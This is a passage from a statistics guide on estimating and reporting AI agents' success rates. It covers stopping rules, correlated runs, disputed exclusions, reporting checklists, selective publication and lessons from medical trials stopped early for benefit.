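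Tuning is harmless if it ends before the campaign begins. The lens-design agent went through versions V1 to V22.7, and Khalilian and colleagues treat all comparisons from that period as exploratory. They then froze the protocol and code for a separate benchmark and did not rerun or replace any of its runs.

After some runs crashed for lack of memory, Arjmandi gave several set-ups more memory and logged the change before collecting the affected data. Every entry in the results file also carried an identifier computed from the configuration, which can be used to check which runs shared a set-up. A small team can add such an identifier with a few lines of code.

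### When runs depend on each other

Seven runs may contain less information than seven independent ones even if the team counts them all correctly. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ (0 for independent runs, 1 for runs that always agree), the variance of the raw rate for a fixed number of runs n is

p(1 − p)/n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance, is therefore n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.2, seven runs have an effective sample size of 3.2. It stays below 1/ρ, here 5, however many runs the team makes.

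A changing model endpoint (the address through which the provider serves the model) can produce this much correlation. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time on some days and 90% on others, equally often, perhaps because the provider switches between versions. The average rate is then 70%, and runs on the same day have a correlation of 0.19. Seven runs in one day estimate that average about as precisely as three runs on separate days, and a hundred runs in one day do so about as precisely as five on separate days.

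Arjmandi's program checked the name of the served model before each stage. It also asked each model for its training cutoff date, but DeepSeek gave three different answers, so the study treated those replies as advisory. Woolford and Suzuki used a rented model and alternated between the two methods they were comparing, so that any change at the provider would affect both about equally. Alternating protects the comparison but doesn't make either method's success rate more certain.

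Shared memory can be worse. In an extreme case, an agent reads its notes from the first run and repeats its outcome in every later run. If the first run succeeds half the time, half of the campaigns end at 5 of 5 and the other half reach the cap at 0 of 20. The corrected estimates are 100% and 0%, the same as the raw rates.

No correction for the stopping rule can fix dependence between runs, because the corrected estimate and its intervals assume that runs are independent. Remedies such as using a fresh container for every run and spreading runs over several days have to be planned before data collection starts.

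Repeated runs of one task are dependent only if the claim covers other tasks too. Seven runs of one software repair can estimate p for that repair, but they sample only one task from software repair as a whole. In Arjmandi's study, the 160 runs with Anthropic's harness covered 80 tasks twice each, and the 95% interval for the average success rate was ±10.2 points. About 92 independent runs would give an equally wide interval, because an agent that solves a task once usually solves it again.

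Treating related designs as independent can make a doubtful result look significant. Khalilian and colleagues found that 17.2% of their agent's designs passed every test, compared with 12.1% of random variations on existing designs, a difference with a p-value of 0.011. But many of the variations descended from the same earlier designs, and analysing each family of variations as a unit raised the p-value to 0.095.

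In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) put the same 465 proposed code changes through three models and called the results "three correlated replications". They analysed each model separately, which avoided the mistake of pooling the results as if they had three times as much data.

### Best and worst cases for disputed runs

When nobody can tell whether a fault or the agent caused a failure, the team can calculate the success rate twice, counting every disputed run first as a failure and then as a success. With a fixed number of runs, the gap between the two rates is the number of disputed runs divided by the total, so each disputed run in a set of seven runs widens the gap by 14 percentage points. DeepSeek's success rate ranges from 17.5% to 26%, depending on how its seven ungraded runs are counted.

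Under a target-count rule, an extra success would also have ended the campaign sooner. Suppose again that the two failures came on the third and fifth runs, and that both are in dispute:

| Assumption | Result | Corrected estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were real failures | 5 of 7 | 67% | 29% to 96% |
| One would have succeeded | 5 of 6 | 80% | 36% to 99.5% |
| Both would have succeeded | 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

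Discarding both failures, as the team did at the start of this section, also gives 5 of 5. Under this rule, discarding the disputed failures has the same effect as assuming they would all have succeeded. A cautious report would give both estimates, 67% and 100%, and an interval from the lowest limit to the highest, 29% to 100%.

Disputed successes are harder to handle. If one of the five successes turns out to be invalid, the team has 4 of 7 and hasn't reached its target, so it should continue if the set-up is still the same.

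Assuming the worst about missing results can change the conclusion of a much larger study. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* tested whether cutting off network access during grading would make the grader reject patches it had previously accepted. The grader rejected none of the 59 patches that the change could affect, which puts the upper limit on the rejection rate at about 5% if the patches are independent. Another 13 patches could not be evaluated. If all of them count as rejections, the limit rises to 27%.

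Woolford and Suzuki's result also depends on how harshly the capped runs are scored. Their method beat pi-vcc under all three of their scorings. A harsher scoring would count all of their method's capped runs as failures and all of pi-vcc's as successes. Their method would then have 22 successes out of 35 against pi-vcc's 16 out of 35, a difference that is no longer significant at the 5% level. That scoring is probably too harsh, since only two of pi-vcc's four capped runs seemed to be on course to succeed.

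## Writing the report and judging one written by others

One paragraph can hold everything a reader needs to check the 5-of-7 campaign. If it omits the stopping rule, the reader can still calculate the estimate under each likely rule, and for 5 of 7 these estimates range from 56% to 71%. Leaving out whole campaigns does more damage than leaving out the rule, because when teams publish only the campaigns that reached their target, even correctly calculated estimates are far too high.

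### What a report has to state

Medical journals ask that reports of randomised trials follow a checklist called CONSORT. Its current guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, says a report should state how many participants entered the trial, how many the analysis included, why any were left out, and why the trial ended. A report that excludes participants for a "protocol deviation" also has to explain what happened.

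*Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 trials that ended early because the treatment seemed to work. It checked whether each trial's report gave the planned sample size, the interim analysis that ended the trial, whether a stopping rule informed the decision, and an analysis adjusted for stopping early. Reports of 135 trials omitted at least one of these, most often the adjusted analysis.

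For a small agent campaign, the minimum is:

- every run the team started, with the results in order
- the number of successes
- each excluded run, with the reason and the rule that allowed the exclusion
- the stopping rule, and whether the team followed it
- the raw rate and the corrected estimate, and which of them the team registered as its main result
- the interval and the method behind it
- each departure from the plan, with its date and its effect on the result
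- a link to the registration

A report can give the order of seven results in seven letters, and readers can use that order to rule out some stopping rules that are consistent with the totals.

The CONSORT guidance on stopping a trial at its planned number of events doesn't apply to agent campaigns. It classes such stopping as unlikely to cause bias. In a trial with two groups, events such as heart attacks come from both, so stopping at a set total favours neither. In an agent campaign the events are the successes, and stopping at a set number of them inflates the success rate.

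Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, recommend reporting the corrected estimate beside the raw one and stating in advance which is the main one. They warn against reading the gap between the two as the error in this particular result, and suggest showing the size of the bias over a plausible range of true values. For the example's rule, the bias is between 1.5 and 5 percentage points for p from 30% to 90%.

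Exclusions are easiest to check in a table. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, lists 11 ways a run can end and marks each as counted or replaced. If an agent uses all 48 actions without succeeding, the run counts as a failure. If the scoring program breaks, the researchers fix it and replace the run with a new one.

It also helps to give the success rate without the exclusions. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) ran each configuration 882 times, with a simulated user answering the agent's questions. An audit found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The paper excluded a run only if a wrong answer could have changed the result on a criterion that the run had failed. This rule never removes a success, so it can only raise the rates, which gives readers good reason to distrust it. But the paper also reports that without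 these exclusions no configuration's rate would change by more than 0.8 points, so the rule had little effect on the results.

Sometimes a team discovers a fault that affects what a success means. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, tested whether a simulated robot arm does better when its model can look up lessons from earlier attempts. The simulator reset the scene after 24 seconds, and longer attempts carried on in the new scene. Tu kept the original scoring for the main result and registered a stricter count to report beside it, which accepts only successes before the reset. Looking up lessons raised the success rate by 34 points on the main count and 36 on the stricter one, so the fault made little difference to that comparison.

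### One campaign, described twice

Here is a report of the example campaign that covers the whole list. As in the sample registration, some of the details are invented.

> Between 2 and 4 November 2026, the team started seven runs of the agent on the attached task and scored all seven. Five succeeded and two failed, in the order S S F S F S S. Both failures had network trouble, but it began after the agent's first action, so the registered exclusion rule does not apply and both runs count. The registered plan was to stop at the fifth success or after 20 scored runs, and the team stopped at the fifth success. The raw rate is 5/7 (71%). Under this rule the raw rate is too high on average, by 1.5 to 5 percentage points if the true rate is between 30% and 90%. The team's pre-registered main estimate corrects for this and is 4/6 (67%). The exact 95% interval for this rule is 29% to 96%. Three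 earlier pilot runs with a different prompt, one of them successful, do not count. The team did not change its plan. The registration, logs and analysis code are at the attached link.

The same facts also support this version:

> In a pre-registered campaign, the agent reached its target of five successes well before the 20-run limit. It succeeded in 71% of runs, or 100% if the team excludes runs with network faults.

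Every number in the second version is correct, but two of them could mislead a reader. Even an agent that fails half the time usually reaches five successes within ten runs, so finishing before the 20-run limit is very weak evidence of reliability. The 71% is also given without the number of runs. If it came from 100 runs, the exact interval would be 61% to 80%, and a reader who assumes a test of that size will trust the figure much more than seven runs justify.

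The word "pre-registered" is the most misleading part. The stopping rule was pre-registered, but the word also makes the 100% figure seem more credible, even though that figure depends on an exclusion the registration forbids.

### Reporting changes to the plan

Few studies go exactly as planned, and *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) gives a good example of how to report the changes. Part of the study uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the agent must discover as it plays. The benchmark comes with two harnesses, and the same model scores very differently with each. Lencevicius changed one harness component at a time to find which ones cause the gap. Each of four configurations had one counted run on each of four games.

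The paper lists every change to the registered plan in a table with 13 rows. Each row describes the change, names the dated record that made it, and gives its effect. Three of them, shortened:

| Change | Record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| To save money, Lencevicius dropped a second run of every configuration and game, with some results already known. | Amendment, 9 October | Each score rests on one counted run. |
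| Lencevicius raised a token limit that had ended some runs early, and replaced one run after seeing how it had gone. | Amendment, 10 October | Under the original rules, neither of the two registered predictions holds. |
| One run was missing from a list by mistake. | Decisions log, 12 October | It took place after the others. |

The second row matters most. One of the predictions was that at least half of the gap comes from sending the model its own earlier reasoning with each new request. Without that feature, the original run scored 71 out of 100 and its replacement scored 18. The lower score makes the feature look more useful. The feature accounts for 35% of the gap with the original run and 57% with the replacement, so the prediction holds only if the replacement is used.

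Lencevicius reports both figures and acknowledges that the result depends on which run counts. A reader can go further and treat the prediction as unresolved, because two runs of another configuration on the same game scored 58 and 18, and a difference that large between repeats could produce either result. Reporting only the 16 counted runs, instead of all 21, would have hidden this problem.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied whether agents stop using a broken search tool. They list six deviations from their registered plan and, for most of them, say how much the deviation could have affected the results. In one set of runs, for example, they let the model write up to 8,192 tokens per step instead of the registered 2,048, but only 25 of 7,141 responses exceeded the registered limit.

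Zhang and colleagues also list every registered test with its outcome, including the failures. Their proposed fix makes the agent answer once it has judged five results in a row useless. With Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the success rate by 2.2 points (p = 0.051), and they mark the test as failed in their table. They kept the registration in their own document and disclose that they did not deposit it with an outside registry, so readers have to take its dates on trust.

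A small campaign needs only a row or two. If the team in the example started an eighth run before noticing the fifth success, and that run failed, the team would record the date, note that the registered estimate excludes the eighth run, and add that including it would make the raw rate 5 of 8.

If the plan doesn't cover what went wrong, the team can still publish the numbers without drawing the planned conclusion from them. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* did this when a control run in its extension failed. It reported the registered tally, in which 2 of 59 tasks had a rejection, and labelled every limit calculated from that tally as descriptive.

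### When the stopping rule is missing

Many reports give only totals, such as "5 of 7". A reader can then list the stopping rules the team might plausibly have followed, count the possible orders of successes and failures under each, and report the whole range of results.

| Rule the team may have followed | Estimate from 5 of 7 |
|---|---|
| Seven runs, whatever happens | 71% |
| Stop at the fifth success | 67% |
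| Five runs, then two more unless at least four succeeded | 60% |
| From the fifth run on, stop when the raw rate is at least 70%, with a cap of ten | 60% |
| Stop when successes lead failures by three | 56% |
| Stop at the second failure | 83% |

The last rule is possible only if the seventh run failed. If the report shows that the campaign ended on a success, the range is 56% to 71%.

The full order of successes and failures further narrows the possible stopping rules. The order in the model paragraph, S S F S F S S, fits the first five rules in the table. It rules out stopping at two successes in a row, because the team would then have stopped after two runs. If the order had been S S S F S F S, only the first two rules would remain, because the team would have had three more successes than failures after three runs and four successes in its first five.

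A contrived stopping rule can push the estimate much further. If only one order of successes and failures could have ended the campaign at 5 of 7, the estimate is 100% or 0%, depending on whether the first run succeeded. The range is therefore informative only if the list includes only rules that real teams use, and the reader should publish the list with the range.

The reader can fall back on the confidence sequence (22% to 98%) for the interval and the posterior mean with a uniform prior (67%) for a single number, since neither depends on which of these rules the team followed.

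The range is wider for some other results, such as 8 successes in 10 runs, where it goes from 60% under the extension rule to 80% for ten fixed runs. If a decision threshold falls within the range, the reader should ask the team which rule it used.

### Warning signs

A campaign that stops at a target number of successes always ends on a success, so a successful last run is weak evidence that a campaign stopped this way. The evidence from a single report is weak because a campaign fixed at seven runs, with five successes, would still end on a success five times out of seven. A series of reports that all end on a success is stronger evidence. If ten campaigns with fixed run counts each finished at 5 of 7, the chance that all ten ended on a success would be only 3.5%.

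The reported counts can also hint at how a team decided when to stop. Teams that fix the number of runs tend to choose a round one, such as 5, 10 or 20. In "5 of 7" the number of successes is round instead, which suggests that the team kept running until it had five. If several campaigns by one team have results such as 5 of 6, 5 of 9 and 5 of 7, there is little doubt that it did. A rate just above a round figure suggests instead that the team stopped on reaching a target rate, and 5 of 7 fits that too, since it is just over 70%.

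A missing denominator is the most serious warning sign. "The agent completed the task five times" could describe five runs or fifty. A phrase such as "in all valid runs" also leaves out how many runs the team considered invalid.

Readers can sometimes infer the denominator from a percentage. A campaign with fewer than seven runs cannot produce a rate that rounds to 71%, and neither can a campaign with ten, because its rates are all multiples of 10%. A team that reports 71% and mentions ten runs has either left some out or is reporting something other than a simple share of them.

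If a campaign was registered, the reader can check the result against the registration. A team that registered a stop at the fifth success cannot properly report 6 successes in 9 attempts, because it either continued past its target or is reporting a different campaign.

### When only the successes appear

None of these checks helps with an unpublished campaign. Under the plan that stops at the third success or after five runs, an agent whose p is 50% reaches three successes in half of its campaigns. The table shows what a reader would calculate, over many campaigns, from those that reach three successes and from those that don't.

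| Campaigns included | Average raw rate | Average corrected estimate | Total successes ÷ total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that reached the target | 75.6% | 68.8% | 72.7% |
| Those that missed it | 31.3% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| All | 53.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose teams publish only when they reach the target. Their raw rates average 75.6%, and the corrected estimates still average 68.8%, almost 19 points too high. The correction is right only on average over all campaigns, and these teams leave the ones with low estimates unpublished.

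Leaving campaigns unpublished is easy when they cost little. Vaccaro points to psychology, where researchers reported selectively for years. When a large project repeated published studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats had statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects were about half as large.

A public registry lets a reader put bounds on the overall success rate even when some campaigns go unpublished. Suppose a registry lists 32 campaigns under the plan above, and 16 of them have published results, all on target, with 48 successes in 66 runs. If the other 16 missed the target, each made five runs and had at most two successes. The success rate across all 32 campaigns is then between 48 of 146 and 80 of 146, or 33% to 55%, far below the 72.7% from the published campaigns.

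### Adding campaigns together

In the bottom row of the table, dividing all the successes by all the runs gives exactly the true 50% without any correction, while averaging the raw rates gives 53.4%.

The reason is Wald's identity. Over many campaigns, the average number of successes per campaign approaches p · E[N] and the average number of runs approaches E[N], so their ratio approaches p.

An average of rates gives a 3 of 3 the same weight as a 1 of 5, and adding more campaigns brings it closer to a value that is too high. With two or three campaigns, even the combined rate is somewhat biased. Two campaigns that each stop at the fifth success are equivalent to one that stops at the tenth, so for p = 70% their combined rate averages 72.0%.

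The campaigns can follow different stopping rules, but they have to estimate the same p. Suppose that half of them test an agent with p = 50% and half an agent with p = 90%, and all stop at the fifth success. The weaker agent needs ten runs on average and the stronger one fewer than six, so the weaker agent accounts for most of the runs. The combined rate therefore settles at 64%, although the two agents average 70%. In that case it is better to average the corrected estimates, which gives 70%, than the raw rates, which gives 73%.

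### Medical trials that stopped early

Medicine has a collection of matched trials for studying early stopping, but no comparable collection of agent campaigns exists. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) matched 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment looked good with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. The reviewers who chose the matches could not see the trials' results.

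For each trial they calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. They then divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by that in the completed ones. This ratio averaged 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the completed trials showed that a treatment cuts the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% cut. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

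The gap was much larger in trials that stopped after few events:

| Events in the stopped trial | Average ratio of relative risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

A formal stopping rule did not protect trials against exaggerated results. Trials with a rule seemed to exaggerate less at first, but the difference was no longer significant once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events. This agrees with the arithmetic for agents, where writing the rule down in advance does not change the bias.

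Several statisticians objected that the comparison was unfair. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that a trial joins the stopped group because its results look good. They likened this to putting patients in the treatment group after seeing who recovered. Grouping campaigns by whether they reached the target has the same problem. Under the plan that stops at three successes or five runs, campaigns that reach the target average 75.6% and the others 31.3%. That is a gap of 44 points, even though both groups use the same agent and the raw rate's overall bias is only 3.4 points.

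In another letter in the same exchange, Goodman and colleagues argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a selected part of its results. In their view, averaging all the trials removes the excess, and leaving out the stopped ones would create a serious bias.

Simulations support them on this point. In *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses*, Schou, Marschner and Askie combined simulated trials in groups of 4, 12 and 24, some of which could stop early for benefit. Leaving out the stopped trials made the treatment look weaker than it was. Including every trial gave an approximately unbiased result, with the least variability of the four strategies they tried. Schou and Marschner had found earlier, in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (2011), that the usual weighting by sample size worsens the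 bias from leaving out stopped trials, because the trials with the most biased estimates also receive the most excess weight. The table above has the same pattern, since a reader who discards every campaign that reached its target is left with 31.3%.

Low results in the completed trials can explain only a small part of the 0.71. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* cites Schou and Marschner's estimate that the underestimate is roughly 10–20% for well-sized trials that had one chance to stop, halfway through, and didn't. But only 55 of the 424 completed trials reported a planned stopping rule, so most of the gap has to come from high results in the stopped trials.

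Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied to the letters with a second comparison, this time between the stopped trials and all the trials, including the stopped ones. The ratio was then 0.85, still a considerable exaggeration. They added that stopped trials carry more weight in real reviews than theory predicts, perhaps because disappointing trials go unpublished or because of a "freezing effect", in which an apparent success discourages others from repeating the work.

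The freezing effect is easy to reproduce with agents. Suppose a second team repeats a three-or-five campaign only if the first one missed its target, and a reader pools all the runs. For an agent with p = 50%, the pooled success rate averages 58%, compared with 53% from a single campaign. The average rises because only the poor first results are combined with a second campaign, which does better on average.

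The two sides had moved closer by 2013, when Bassler's group accepted in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early* that combining all trials with appropriate stopping rules exaggerates the benefit only trivially on average. They listed exceptions, including publication bias, late publication of the completed trials, and stopped trials that come early in a series and are followed by few others. Readers should therefore combine all the trials if they have them, and expect a single trial that stopped early to exaggerate the benefit.

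### How far the comparison holds for agents

The mechanism is the same in both fields, and agent campaigns are small, with about five successes, while the group of trials with the most exaggerated results had up to 200 events. But the 0.71 can't be used as a correction for agents, because it describes trials that stopped on unusually good results. Under a target-count rule without a cap, every campaign eventually reaches the target, so the stopped campaigns are not a lucky subset, and the average excess is only about 4 points for p of 60% or 70%. A target-rate rule is the closest match to the medical trials. When a team stops at 70% or more, an agent with p = 50% averages 79% in the campaigns that reach the target.

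Combining campaigns is a weaker remedy for agents than for drugs. Later trials can correct an early one because a drug stays the same for decades, but a provider may replace an agent's model within months, and a campaign on the new version estimates a different p. The first campaign on a version is often also the last, which is the case Bassler's group warned about.

Readers are also more likely to see the lucky results. Five leading medical journals published 68% of the stopped trials and 30% of the completed ones. Agent teams have no equivalent of a trial registry, which would show how many campaigns were run for each impressive one.

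The case for stopping early is also weaker in agent campaigns than in cancer trials. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney argued that ending a cancer trial early gets an effective treatment to patients sooner, and that this outweighs not knowing precisely how well it works. A team that stops an agent campaign at the fifth success usually saves only a few runs. If it can complete all ten, it can report a rate that needs no correction.
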